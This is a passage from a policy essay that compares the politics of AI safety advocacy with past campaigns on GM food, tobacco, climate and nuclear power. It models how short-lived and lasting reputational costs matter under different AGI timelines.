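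Shoppers noticed almost no benefit from GM food, so they lost almost nothing when supermarkets removed it. People who use AI at work every day might resist a rule that made it worse. Expert opinion on the two technologies is also different. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, a paper that treats GM crops as a "precautionary tale" for AI policy, reports that most scientists and policy elites consider the crops safe, whereas many AI researchers say AI is dangerous. If a restriction on AI later proved harmful, critics would find it harder to say that the campaigners had ignored the experts.

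### Tobacco

None of these writers makes tobacco the main precedent, although it resembles current AI politics in several ways. Cigarette makers asked states to preempt local rules, much as AI investors and executives now want Congress to preempt state laws. In both fights, a few rich companies led the opposition to regulation, and campaigners for regulation had supporters in both parties.

The two movements have also split in similar ways. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the policy writer Anton Leicht worries that a badly run popular movement would waste the experts' credibility, and that demands such as a ban on new data centers would draw attention away from the risk of extinction. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will legislate anyway and leave out the concerns of people who don't organize. Tobacco campaigners had a similar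 dispute over the 1997 settlement and still got a federal law twelve years later.

However, tobacco campaigners had decades of medical evidence that cigarettes kill, while AI safety advocates mostly warn about harms that haven't happened yet. The benefits also differ. *Notes* remarks that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, and the same is true of cigarettes. Restricting AI might delay new medicines, a concern that senators who voted against the tobacco companies in 1998 didn't have.

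### A different precedent for each harm

Climate is the best guide to how AI safety could become a matter of partisan identity, because it is the only one of these issues on which party leaders drove voters far apart. Tobacco is the best guide to what happens when donors withdraw, since AI safety depends on a few donors much as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids did. Tobacco is also the closest match for derogatory labels, because "doomer", like "nanny state", is aimed at campaigners rather than a bill.

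Nuclear power is the best example of how a technology and its builders can become stigmatized. Nuclear power and GM food are the only useful cases for judging whether campaigners keep their credibility after they win, and in both they seem to have lost little of it.

The best precedent for access is harder to identify. AI safety advocates are now closer to the position of tobacco campaigners, who could still find Republican votes after a defeat. If AI becomes a partisan issue, advocates will lose those votes, as the climate movement did. They should therefore worry most about repeating the climate fight.

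### What has no close match

Some AI developers ask for rules. Anthropic has backed stricter AI rules from early on, whereas Philip Morris supported the 2009 tobacco law only after decades of fighting regulation. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, as saying that if people worried about climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

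Company support could help or hurt the movement. A legislator may listen more readily to a warning from a company that would have to obey the rule. But voters may suspect that the company wants to burden its competitors, and then trust independent campaigners less too. Advocates also have friends inside the companies, which limits their tactics. *Go Mobilize* points out that the GM protesters who blocked ships had no allies at Monsanto, the seed company, to lose. None of the older fights shows whether company support is worth the loss of credibility.

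The argument that a rival nation would pull ahead has only partial precedents. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would bind the United States without also binding developing countries. Senators feared paying for cuts that other countries didn't make. People who want to stay ahead of China on AI believe the winner will gain a military lead, which a country doesn't get by burning more coal. *Notes* says that many climate advocates dismissed China as an obstacle, and that it now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels. But China had a commercial reason to make them, so its success with solar doesn't show that it would agree to limit AI.

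The 1980s campaign to freeze nuclear weapons is a closer precedent. According to Harrison, President Reagan first suggested that the Soviet Union had manipulated the protesters and later told them "I'm with you". Harrison thinks the protests made this shift 20 to 40 percentage points more likely. An accusation of helping a rival can evidently fade quickly if the president who made it changes his mind. But the freeze would have bound both the United States and the Soviet Union, so it is a poor precedent for an American pause that China doesn't join.

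### How timelines change which costs matter

AI safety advocates may also have much less time than earlier movements had. Many of them expect the most important decisions to come before or soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forecasts of when it will arrive vary widely. In July 2026, the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That survey uses a stricter definition, which explains some of the difference, and the institute believes the median expert is underestimating progress.

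These dates are about 2, 6 and 24 years away. We can put them into the half-life formula with the same two hypothetical costs, an angry campaign that people soon forget (A) and a slight distrust that persists (B).

| If decisions matter for | A: 30 points, half-life 2 years | B: 10 points, half-life 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | about 43 point-years | about 19 |
| 6 years | about 76 | about 52 |
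| 24 years | about 87 | about 145 |

The short-lived cost (A) does more harm than the lasting one (B) over 2 or 6 years. But someone who thought the three periods equally likely should expect about 69 point-years of harm from A and 72 from B, because B does so much harm over the third period. An advocate who thinks AGI will probably arrive soon therefore still has reason to care about lasting harm, unless they are very confident that it will.

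Over only two years, the harms that matter most are sudden ones, such as a large donor leaving or an important sponsor losing their seat. Tobacco campaigners took up to six years to regain Republican votes, which would be too slow on that timeline. Partisan identity builds up over repeated fights, so it matters more over 24 years.

If regret over limits on AI took as long as regret over American limits on reactors, credibility after a victory would hardly matter in any of these periods. Regret might come sooner with AI. If a country paused AI development for three years and its rival used the time to develop valuable medicines, voters wouldn't take decades to notice.

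The arrival of AGI may not end the need for rules. *The current AI strategic landscape* says there is probably no time for slow progress, while the 2023 essay on climate lessons advises advocates to prepare for a long campaign. An advocate who wrongly acts as if only two years matter will live with the damage for much longer.

AI safety advocates who name a year for AGI may also have to explain a missed deadline, as climate campaigners did. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, points out that both movements warn of a point of no return. According to *Notes*, many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had never described it as one. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, campaigners had to explain why the fight wasn't already lost.

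### What would change the ranking

The clearest sign that AI is following climate's path would be a widening partisan gap on a question that the same pollster asks repeatedly. A good one to track is Annenberg's question on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI. If the gap stayed above 35 points in three surveys over at least 18 months, and Republican support for regulation fell, climate would become the main precedent for access as well as identity. In 2009, shortly before the House passed its climate bill, the parties were about 35 points apart on whether global warming had begun. If the gap on AI stayed below 25 points through a long fight over a binding federal law, tobacco would look like the better guide.

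A Senate vote on such a law would be even more informative. If about a quarter of Republican senators voted for it, as they did for McCain's tobacco bill, that would suggest advocates could recover from losing the vote.

An AI accident that killed many people would make nuclear power a closer precedent, especially if voters blamed the technology as a whole and not one company. If total funding for AI safety fell for two years after a defeat in Congress, without a crash in AI stocks to explain it, losing donors would be a greater danger than either the climate or the tobacco precedent suggests.

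Dependence on AI will probably change the scores even if nothing dramatic happens. A carbon limit deprives many people of something they need, because fossil fuels account for 84 percent of the world's energy use, according to Harrison. If hospitals, banks and power grids come to rely on advanced AI, restricting it will do the same to far more people than it would today, and GM food will become a much worse guide.
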